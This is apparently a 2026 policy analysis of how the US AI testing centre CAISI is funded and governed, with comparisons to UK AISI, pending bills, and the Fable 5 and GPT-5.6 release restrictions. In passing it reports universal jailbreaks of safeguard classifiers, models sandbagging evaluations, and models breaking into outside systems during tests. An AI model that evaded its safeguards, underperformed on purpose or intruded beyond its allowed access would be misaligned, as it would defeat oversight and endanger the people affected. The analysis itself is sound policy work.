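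Developers contribute in kind by providing access to models, including unreleased versions and versions with fewer safeguards, and the computing power needed to run them. Their engineers also spend time explaining the safeguards and fixing the faults that testers find.

NIST does not put a value on this help. As a hypothetical example, suppose a test has 500 tasks, the model tries each one ten times, and each attempt costs $4 at the developer's normal prices. One full run would cost $20,000, and testing three versions of the model would cost $60,000. Two engineers who spent a month preparing those versions could easily cost the developer another $60,000.

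With a bigger budget, CAISI could pay for the computing itself, but even $84 million a year would not give it the right to access unreleased models.

The law on cooperative research would let a developer pay CAISI's parent agency, NIST, because NIST is a federal laboratory. A bill called the EPIC Act would provide another way to bring in private money by creating a nonprofit NIST Foundation. Companies and charities could give money to the foundation, which could then pay for activities such as fellowships at CAISI. IFP supports the idea but expects CAISI's core work to remain publicly funded.

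A foundation could help CAISI recruit people whom it can't attract on a government salary. But if OpenAI paid for a fellowship and the fellow tested an OpenAI model, outsiders would reasonably wonder whether the fellow had been lenient. The foundation could reduce this problem by pooling donations and giving donors no say in who becomes a fellow, or by taking money for CAISI only from donors that do not develop AI.

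### How Britain pays for similar work

Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI's funding is $15 million, so UK AISI's would be nearly $90 million. UK AISI would also have almost twice as much money per employee, which could pay for higher salaries, more computing or more outside research.

IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on CAISI to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to UK AISI. This seems too high. The US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, so by Transformer's figures the equivalent would be about $360 million. Even this comparison exaggerates the difference, since some American testing takes place at the NSA and the national laboratories. British intelligence agencies also have their own specialists, but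 the American nuclear and intelligence establishments are much larger.

Britain is trying a different funding model for the new AI Biosecurity Lab, combining public money with support from AI developers. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, promises £100 million of public money. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab will be an independent nonprofit, and the government also hopes to attract charitable donations.

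The company contributions are worth less than the same amount in cash. The lab can't use model credits to pay a biologist or rent a laboratory, and credits from Anthropic are useful only for running Anthropic's models. If the companies count the credits at their normal prices, the contributions will cost them less than £200 million. The government has not explained how it valued the credits.

The arrangement may work well for this lab because its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It needs a lot of access to powerful models and will not mainly be judging the companies that supply them. But CAISI has to tell developers when their safeguards fail. If two-thirds of its resources came from those developers, as at the British lab, any of them could respond to an unwelcome finding by offering less the following year. Developers can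 already respond by limiting access to their models, and CAISI would be even weaker if it also relied on them for most of its budget.

### Government research programmes

The government also funds AI research outside these testing arrangements. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI work on a research programme with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists the programme's three subjects: interpretability (understanding how AI systems work internally), control (keeping them under human control) and robustness (making them withstand attacks).

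All three could improve safeguards. For instance, if researchers could reliably identify dangerous requests from a model's internal activity, a developer might be able to block the answers even when attackers had disguised the requests in code. Testers might also be able to tell whether a model was deliberately doing badly in an evaluation.

The Action Plan provided no money for the programme, and its recommendations do not bind the agencies. None of the agencies appears to have announced a joint budget or results. NIST's 2027 budget request assigns CAISI's funding increase to testing and evaluations and does not mention the programme. IFP expects that a CAISI with $26 million a year could not collaborate with DARPA at all. An adequately equipped centre could assign a small team to the collaboration.

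Other AI research shows how the government and companies can share costs. NSF is contributing $75 million and the chip designer Nvidia $77 million to a project by the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, to build open models for science. NIST plans to spend up to $70 million over five years on an institute for AI in manufacturing, with at least as much from non-federal sources. These projects are meant to produce tools that the contributors can use. A company has less reason to pay for research that might expose faults in its own product, so safety testing probably needs a larger share of public money.

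#### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's best-known collaboration with AI developers was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that could find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and each donated $350,000 in model credits, or $50,000 for each of the seven finalists. DARPA paid $8.5 million in prizes to the top three teams, including $4 million to the winner, Team Atlanta.

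For the final, the organisers planted flaws in real programs. The teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152, far less than an expert would charge for days of work. The finalists made their systems open source, so companies and volunteers could use them to protect their own programs.

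The contest produced clearer results than most joint work on AI safety because it was easy to check whether a repair stopped an attack without breaking the program. But the teams used AI to secure ordinary software and did not test the models' own safeguards. The companies' contribution of about $1 million in credits was also useful publicity for their products. A contest to find weaknesses in those products would be less flattering, although several developers have sponsored Gray Swan's competitions of that kind.

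### What a statute would change

CAISI's duties come from the executive branch, which can change them without a vote in Congress. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

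A statute could make CAISI permanent and give it duties that a new secretary could not rewrite. It could also authorise a budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in annual spending laws. Congress could authorise $20 million a year, for example, and appropriate only $10 million.

Making CAISI permanent would not by itself oblige companies to do anything. Congress would have to impose duties on them separately, for example by requiring them to submit certain models for testing before release. A permanent centre also might not be independent of the White House unless the law protected its director from dismissal or required it to publish its findings.

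Two House proposals take different approaches:

| | CAISI in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decisions by the executive branch | Statute | Statute |
| Money | About $15 million | $20 million a year authorised for 2027–2032 | $100 million authorised |
| Location | NIST | NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
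| Private auditors | No role | No role | Licenses and oversees them |
| New duty for frontier developers | None | None | Have a licensed auditor |

#### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law largely as it is and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee also approved a bill that day for a voluntary NIST programme to track flaws in AI systems.

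Obernolte himself called the $20 million a year "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because he did not yet know how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported an increase but worried that it could endanger the bill. According to Transformer's sources, House rules prevented the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill would therefore authorise less than the $27 million the administration requested for 2027.

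The bill would also limit how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too. If Congress later increased the budget, CAISI might have money for specialists it was not allowed to hire.

Another provision would require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, since a department responsible for economic growth may be reluctant to obstruct a profitable product. CAISI could move to the Department of Energy, which already has supercomputers and nuclear weapons specialists, or to the State or Defense Department. But at NIST, it works alongside experts in measurement and technical standards. Companies are also used to working with NIST voluntarily, and they might be more guarded with a department that builds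 weapons.

The committee's vote did not make the bill law, and the full House does not appear to have voted on it.

#### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act is a much broader discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license private organisations to audit advanced models. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor.

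Companies can already hire auditors, but they can choose lenient ones. Under a licensing system, CAISI could refuse a licence to an auditor without the necessary skills and, presumably, withdraw one from an auditor that did careless work. The auditors would do most of the testing, so CAISI would not need enough staff to examine every model itself. It would still need staff to check the auditors, which is one reason the larger budget makes sense.

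The draft would require developers to undergo outside audits, but not to follow the auditors' recommendations. If an auditor found that a chatbot gave real help with a pathogen, the company could still release it.

The draft would override many state laws on AI, and this provision has met more opposition than the section on CAISI. Most House Democrats found it too broad. Transformer reported in the summer that this had all but ended the draft's chances of passing in the current Congress. Its drafters had not introduced it as a bill and were trying to pass parts of it separately, including the section on CAISI.

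#### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic has been circulating its own proposal in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if officials convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, so the government would have less control over their quality than under the Great American AI Act.

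The court requirement would protect companies from officials who wanted to block a model for political reasons, a concern for Anthropic after its disputes with the administration in 2026. But the test would be hard to meet. Biologists might show that a model helped beginners with a dangerous procedure, while having no evidence that anyone was about to use it in an attack. A judge could then find the risk serious but not imminent, and the company could release the model.

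Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They also had reason to be suspicious of testing rules written by a company that sells AI models. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". No member of Congress appears to have introduced the proposal.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then expire, and their supporters have to introduce them again in the new Congress.

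## Does voluntary collaboration make AI safer?

Government testers have found serious flaws in several products, and the developers have repaired them. A general claim that voluntary collaboration makes AI safer needs more than these examples. It rests on four premises:

1. Developers give government testers enough access to their models.
2. The testers find dangers that the developers would have missed.
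3. Developers change what they release because of the findings.
4. People outside the companies and the government can tell whether this happened.

If testers can examine a model and find a flaw, and the developer fixes it, that is enough to make the model safer, because the fix protects even users who never hear about it. But if outsiders can't check that this happened, Congress and the public have to take the benefit on trust.

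A weakness in access, discovery or repair limits the value of the other two. Nobody has measured the real percentages, but suppose developers give enough access to 80% of important models, testers find half of the serious flaws that developers missed in those models, and developers repair three-quarters of the flaws reported. The collaboration would then remove 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 30%, of the serious flaws that would otherwise have reached the public. If developers repaired every reported flaw, the figure would rise only to 40%.

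### Access to the models

The best-known American developers give government testers access to models before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of red-teaming on Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total on this testing. OpenAI also showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it.

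However, the companies that most need testing can refuse it. Careful developers have a reason to take part because they get a free second opinion, but careless ones may not want to find out about problems with their models or let officials find out. The models that the government tests could therefore be safer than the ones it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in the programme under Executive Order 14409 if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the reviews are too short.

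Defenders of the voluntary system can reply that a large company can't refuse quietly. When Meta was the only major American developer without a review agreement, the administration pressed it to accept one, and news outlets reported this. But such pressure works poorly on small, little-known companies. It also doesn't determine how much time testers get, and NIST has never announced a minimum. Access seems adequate for the leading American models with private weights but unreliable for the rest.

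### What government testers add

The flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers are the clearest evidence that government testers find problems developers miss. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 is also strong evidence. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied for the test.

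But the developers might have found some of these flaws themselves a week later. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population from two samples, and it could also help estimate the number of flaws in a model. Suppose a company's team finds 20 serious flaws, a government team working separately finds 15, and five flaws are on both lists. The government team has found ten that the company missed. It also found a quarter of the company's 20, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of all the flaws, which would make the total roughly 60. The two teams together have found 30, so about 30 remain.

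The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither assumption fully holds when a developer gives the testers a list of known weaknesses, as Anthropic has done. Still, a company could publish the three numbers without revealing anything useful to an attacker, but none appears to have done so.

Fable 5 raises doubts about this kind of testing. After many hours of red-teaming, researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led the government to restrict the model. Anthropic says that the bypass was minor and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic is right, the testers may have looked for a universal jailbreak, which would be more serious, and correctly found none. Even so, a team of any size will miss some weaknesses that others find after launch.

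#### Credit in the companies' system cards

Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by its American counterpart, CAISI.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) fits this description, with three headings for UK AISI's work and none for CAISI's. However, only one of the three is about attacks on safeguards. The others are about alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and how well people can monitor the model.

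The pattern also doesn't hold for every card. OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 has headings for both CAISI's and UK AISI's hacking evaluations. The GPT-5.6 card has no heading for CAISI, although CAISI tested that model too. Officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing assessments, which may have made it reluctant to let a company describe its work, but neither side has given this as the reason. The cards are good evidence that UK AISI's findings reach the public more often than CAISI's, but weaker evidence that CAISI finds less.

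### Whether findings change releases

OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a business day, and Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its classifiers. Both repairs were in the companies' interest, and neither required withdrawing a product. Delaying or withdrawing a leading model costs far more. The government brought about one delay and one withdrawal in June 2026, but CAISI's testers don't seem to have made either decision.

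#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that Anthropic itself had warned that Fable 5 without its safeguards "could be misused to cause serious damage".

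At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The Commerce Department had used its power over exports, which normally lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

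*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

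On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in exchange Commerce Secretary Lutnick got Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

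The episode led Anthropic to add the new classifier to a released product, but this may not have made anyone much safer. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still gets nothing dangerous. Anthropic believes the Amazon bypass got answers only to requests of this kind. Fable 5 now passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration of an attack. By Anthropic's account, then, the new classifier took little away from attackers and inconvenienced programmers.

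Officials had just learned that people could bypass a safeguard that, according to Anthropic, protected the public from serious damage. They couldn't be sure that afternoon that the technique would remain limited in scope, and hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. The government could reasonably cite these facts to justify a quick pause while experts checked, but they are a weaker justification for more than two weeks of restrictions without a public explanation of the technical evidence.

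CAISI's testers were the obvious people to do the checking. According to Transformer, they seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then the centre's director, received a briefing on its abilities. But the decision resulted from a contest for influence among David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI contributed most clearly near the end, when it tested the old and new safeguards.

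#### GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. An Axios source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

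Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the day before the request became public. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware cites sources who say he warned Altman not to release it without approval.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. It gave the government customers' names and received its comments on them. Quartz (2026) reports that the first group had 20 partners and cites a memo in which Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but did not want it to become the "long-term default".

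CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI had technical experts stay in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that approval had been given: "No such permission is required or granted".

That was legally correct, since Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory approval and OpenAI had received no order. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's best model off the market within three days of its launch. A company in that position could reasonably treat a request as close to an instruction.

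The two episodes differed in several ways:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Its concern | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos |
| Its means | Export control order | Request from two White House offices |
| Access during the restriction | None at first, then some US organisations for Mythos 5 | Approved partners, 20 at first |
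| Time until public access | 19 days | 13 days |
| CAISI's known part | Apparently tested the model before the order; tested the safeguards afterwards | Tested the model during the preview |

The delay to GPT-5.6 looks more like a result of testing, because CAISI did its work before the public release. But no public account seems to identify a flaw that CAISI found or a change that OpenAI made in response. According to Roytburg and Nolan, OpenAI had already planned two more weeks of testing by human experts before the full launch, so some of the delay may have made little difference to the company. The testers could have spent the 13 days checking the model and found nothing alarming, or officials could have needed the time to agree among themselves.

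Cooperation before launch doesn't explain why one company got a request and the other an order. Anthropic had worked with the government for about ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order, and its testing arrangements went back nearly two years. The Amazon report may explain the difference, since officials had a specific bypass to worry about. The administration's bad relations with Anthropic may also have contributed. Because the government published no standard for either decision, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

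Testing can therefore influence a release, but in these cases political officials decided how much weight to give it. A CAISI finding in June that the Amazon bypass was harmless would not have obliged anyone to lift the order. If CAISI had found GPT-5.6 dangerous, it could have stopped the launch only through persuasion or another agency's powers.

### What outsiders can check

It is unclear even whether the government approves models. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to the Miami Herald. A week later, a White House official told Axios that the government grants no such permission.

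The public learned of CAISI's high opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic. The Miami Herald then reported that CAISI had independently tested and "approved" the safeguards, which is a stronger claim, and CAISI has no power to approve anything. CAISI could have cleared this up with a short statement describing what it tested and for how long.

Confidential testing can make AI safer, as its supporters would argue. A repaired flaw stays repaired whether or not anyone reads about it, and companies may share more in private. But most of the people who decide whether the arrangement deserves more money or legal powers are outsiders, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

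UK AISI's publications show that a government body can disclose some findings and keep its access, at least for a time. Outsiders know about the US decisions of June and July 2026 mainly from company statements and anonymous sources. They can tell that testing took place, but usually not what difference it made.

### Independence from companies and politicians

CAISI depends on developers for the models it tests, and its staff come from a small field where most senior people have worked for a developer. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI. This experience is useful because someone who has trained a model knows where to look for weaknesses. But a tester who has former colleagues at a company, or hopes to work there, may judge its models more leniently.

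Offers of help can have a similar effect. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to assign staff to work alongside government evaluators, provide computing power for testing and research, and contribute evaluations for the government to use across the industry. CAISI could use the help. But if the government judged Google's and OpenAI's models with Anthropic's tests, it might overlook dangers that Anthropic's staff hadn't thought of, and the rivals might suspect that the tests favoured Anthropic. CAISI could reduce these problems by taking tests from several developers and keeping private tests of its own.

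There is no public evidence that CAISI has softened a finding to please a company. There is much better evidence of political interference. The strongest example is from April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's head after four days. Transformer describes him as highly respected and links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products less than two months earlier.

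A conflict of interest is a more innocent possible explanation for Burns's removal. As head of CAISI, he would have overseen tests of his former employer, Anthropic, and of its competitors, which might have hesitated to share their secrets with him. But Christiano has held a senior post despite having worked at OpenAI. CAISI could also have kept Burns away from decisions about Anthropic, a common way to handle such conflicts.

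The removal could do damage even if it changed no tests. Staff at CAISI now know that someone can lose a job over a connection with an unpopular company. A tester who thinks an Anthropic model is safe may be slower to say so, and one who finds a fault in a model from a company closer to the president may worry about reporting it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Nothing suggests that the gift affected the handling of GPT-5.6, but CAISI's staff work under political appointees, so they would find it hard to reassure people who suspect that it did.

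UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer finds that it has more influence within its own government. It contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect British networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025.

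These connections help UK AISI's warnings reach people who can act on them. They don't make the institute independent, since an official who advises the prime minister may not want to embarrass him. But its main advantage over CAISI seems to be that ministers listen to it and let it publish, and a bigger budget would not give CAISI either.

### The case for compulsory testing

Even a developer that believes the testers' warning may have good commercial reasons to ignore it. Suppose fixing a flaw would delay a release by two weeks and cost the company $40 million in sales, while leaving it in carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so the delay is better for society. But if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its expected loss is $20 million, and releasing the model on time is cheaper.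 A voluntary system works well when the company would bear most of the harm or when the repair is cheap. It works worst for large disasters, which are the reason for testing frontier models.

Competition adds to the problem, because a company that waits while its rival launches may lose customers for years. If the law made both wait, waiting would not put either at a disadvantage to the other.

Compulsory rules could also protect the companies, which in June 2026 had no published criteria to meet and no clear way to appeal. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who calls the government's use of existing powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the country has had an informal licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules.

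Anthropic has come to a similar view. On the day of the order, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Anthropic's support isn't disinterested, because such a law might favor large companies that can afford to comply over new competitors.

The most serious worry about compulsion is that the same officials would run it. An administration that removed CAISI's head after four days might use a legal veto to punish a company it disliked. Congress could limit this danger by requiring a deadline, written reasons and a right to go to court. The order against Anthropic came without detailed reasons, so a well-written law might restrain the government more than the present system does, though a badly written one could be worse.

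Congress could also require testing without requiring approval for release. A developer would have to submit its model, and the testers would have to publish a summary of the results, but the company would still decide when to release the model. A determined company could still launch a dangerous model, though few would want to do so soon after a public warning.

### The case for voluntary testing

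Supporters of the voluntary system think it can keep up with the technology. Engineers and testers can change a test in an afternoon, whereas an agency may need months to change a regulation. The hacking challenges of 2024 were of little use two years later, and a law requiring them would have wasted developers' and testers' time.

This is a good argument against writing test methods into law, but Congress could require testing and leave the methods to specialists. The informal system was also not always quick in 2026, when Fable 5 was off the market for almost three weeks.

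A stronger argument for voluntary collaboration is that companies may be more candid when they choose to take part. Anthropic gave testers a record of known weaknesses, and OpenAI let them read its monitors' reasoning. If testing were compulsory, a company might give the regulator only what the law required, after legal review. The testers would then have a legal right to access the model but know less about where to attack it.

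The events of June weakened this argument. The government received a report of a weakness, and soon afterwards Anthropic had to withdraw its best product. A developer in a voluntary arrangement may now hesitate to tell officials about a similar flaw. A law could protect companies that promptly report and repair a fault, but companies would probably still tell more to testers who keep findings confidential and cannot punish them. An informal system in which officials may suddenly use export controls gives companies little confidence that they can report flaws safely.

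Defenders also fear that delays will help China. American developers compete with Chinese models whose weights anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. If compulsory tests delayed American models by six months, more people might use less protected systems.

This argument is stronger the longer the delay. Two weeks of testing is unlikely to decide the competition with China, but an open-ended review might affect it a great deal. Sudden restrictions do similar harm. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in July 2026, argues that countries which see the US government limit access have a strong reason to build their own models or find other suppliers. It questions whether governments should intervene in releases at all, but calls for a predictable process if they do. DeepLearning.AI's founder sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers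 found the Fable bypass.

Speed and candour are good reasons to keep much of the daily work informal, but less convincing reasons to let a company refuse all testing or to let the government restrict models without published criteria.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the administration chose to rely more on the companies. Trump and six of them signed a short accord after a series of incidents in which models had broken into outside systems during tests. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it sets out:

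- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

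The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. For now the accord imposes no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety.

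The accord's controls operate during training, so they can catch a problem months earlier than a test just before launch. They can also catch problems in models that the company uses only internally, which government testers often don't see.

But all of this depends on managers acting on what their staff tell them. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have taken the warnings more seriously if they had reached it. CAISI has no part in any of the four layers, so its testers might not hear about such a warning either.

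The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Stan, they agreed that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

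The commitment on boards is less firm. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House wrote that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

So each company is due to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will check. This could help if the auditor finds gaps in the draft standards, but it could also let a company choose an auditor who is willing to accept weak standards. Because the standards are internal to each company, two companies could pass their audits after meeting very different requirements.

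Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited assessments of this kind and would benefit if the government required accreditation. But the question is fair, because the accord doesn't give CAISI the power to license auditors, which the Great American AI Act would do. The companies have also set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the commitments announced in December requires them to publish the findings.
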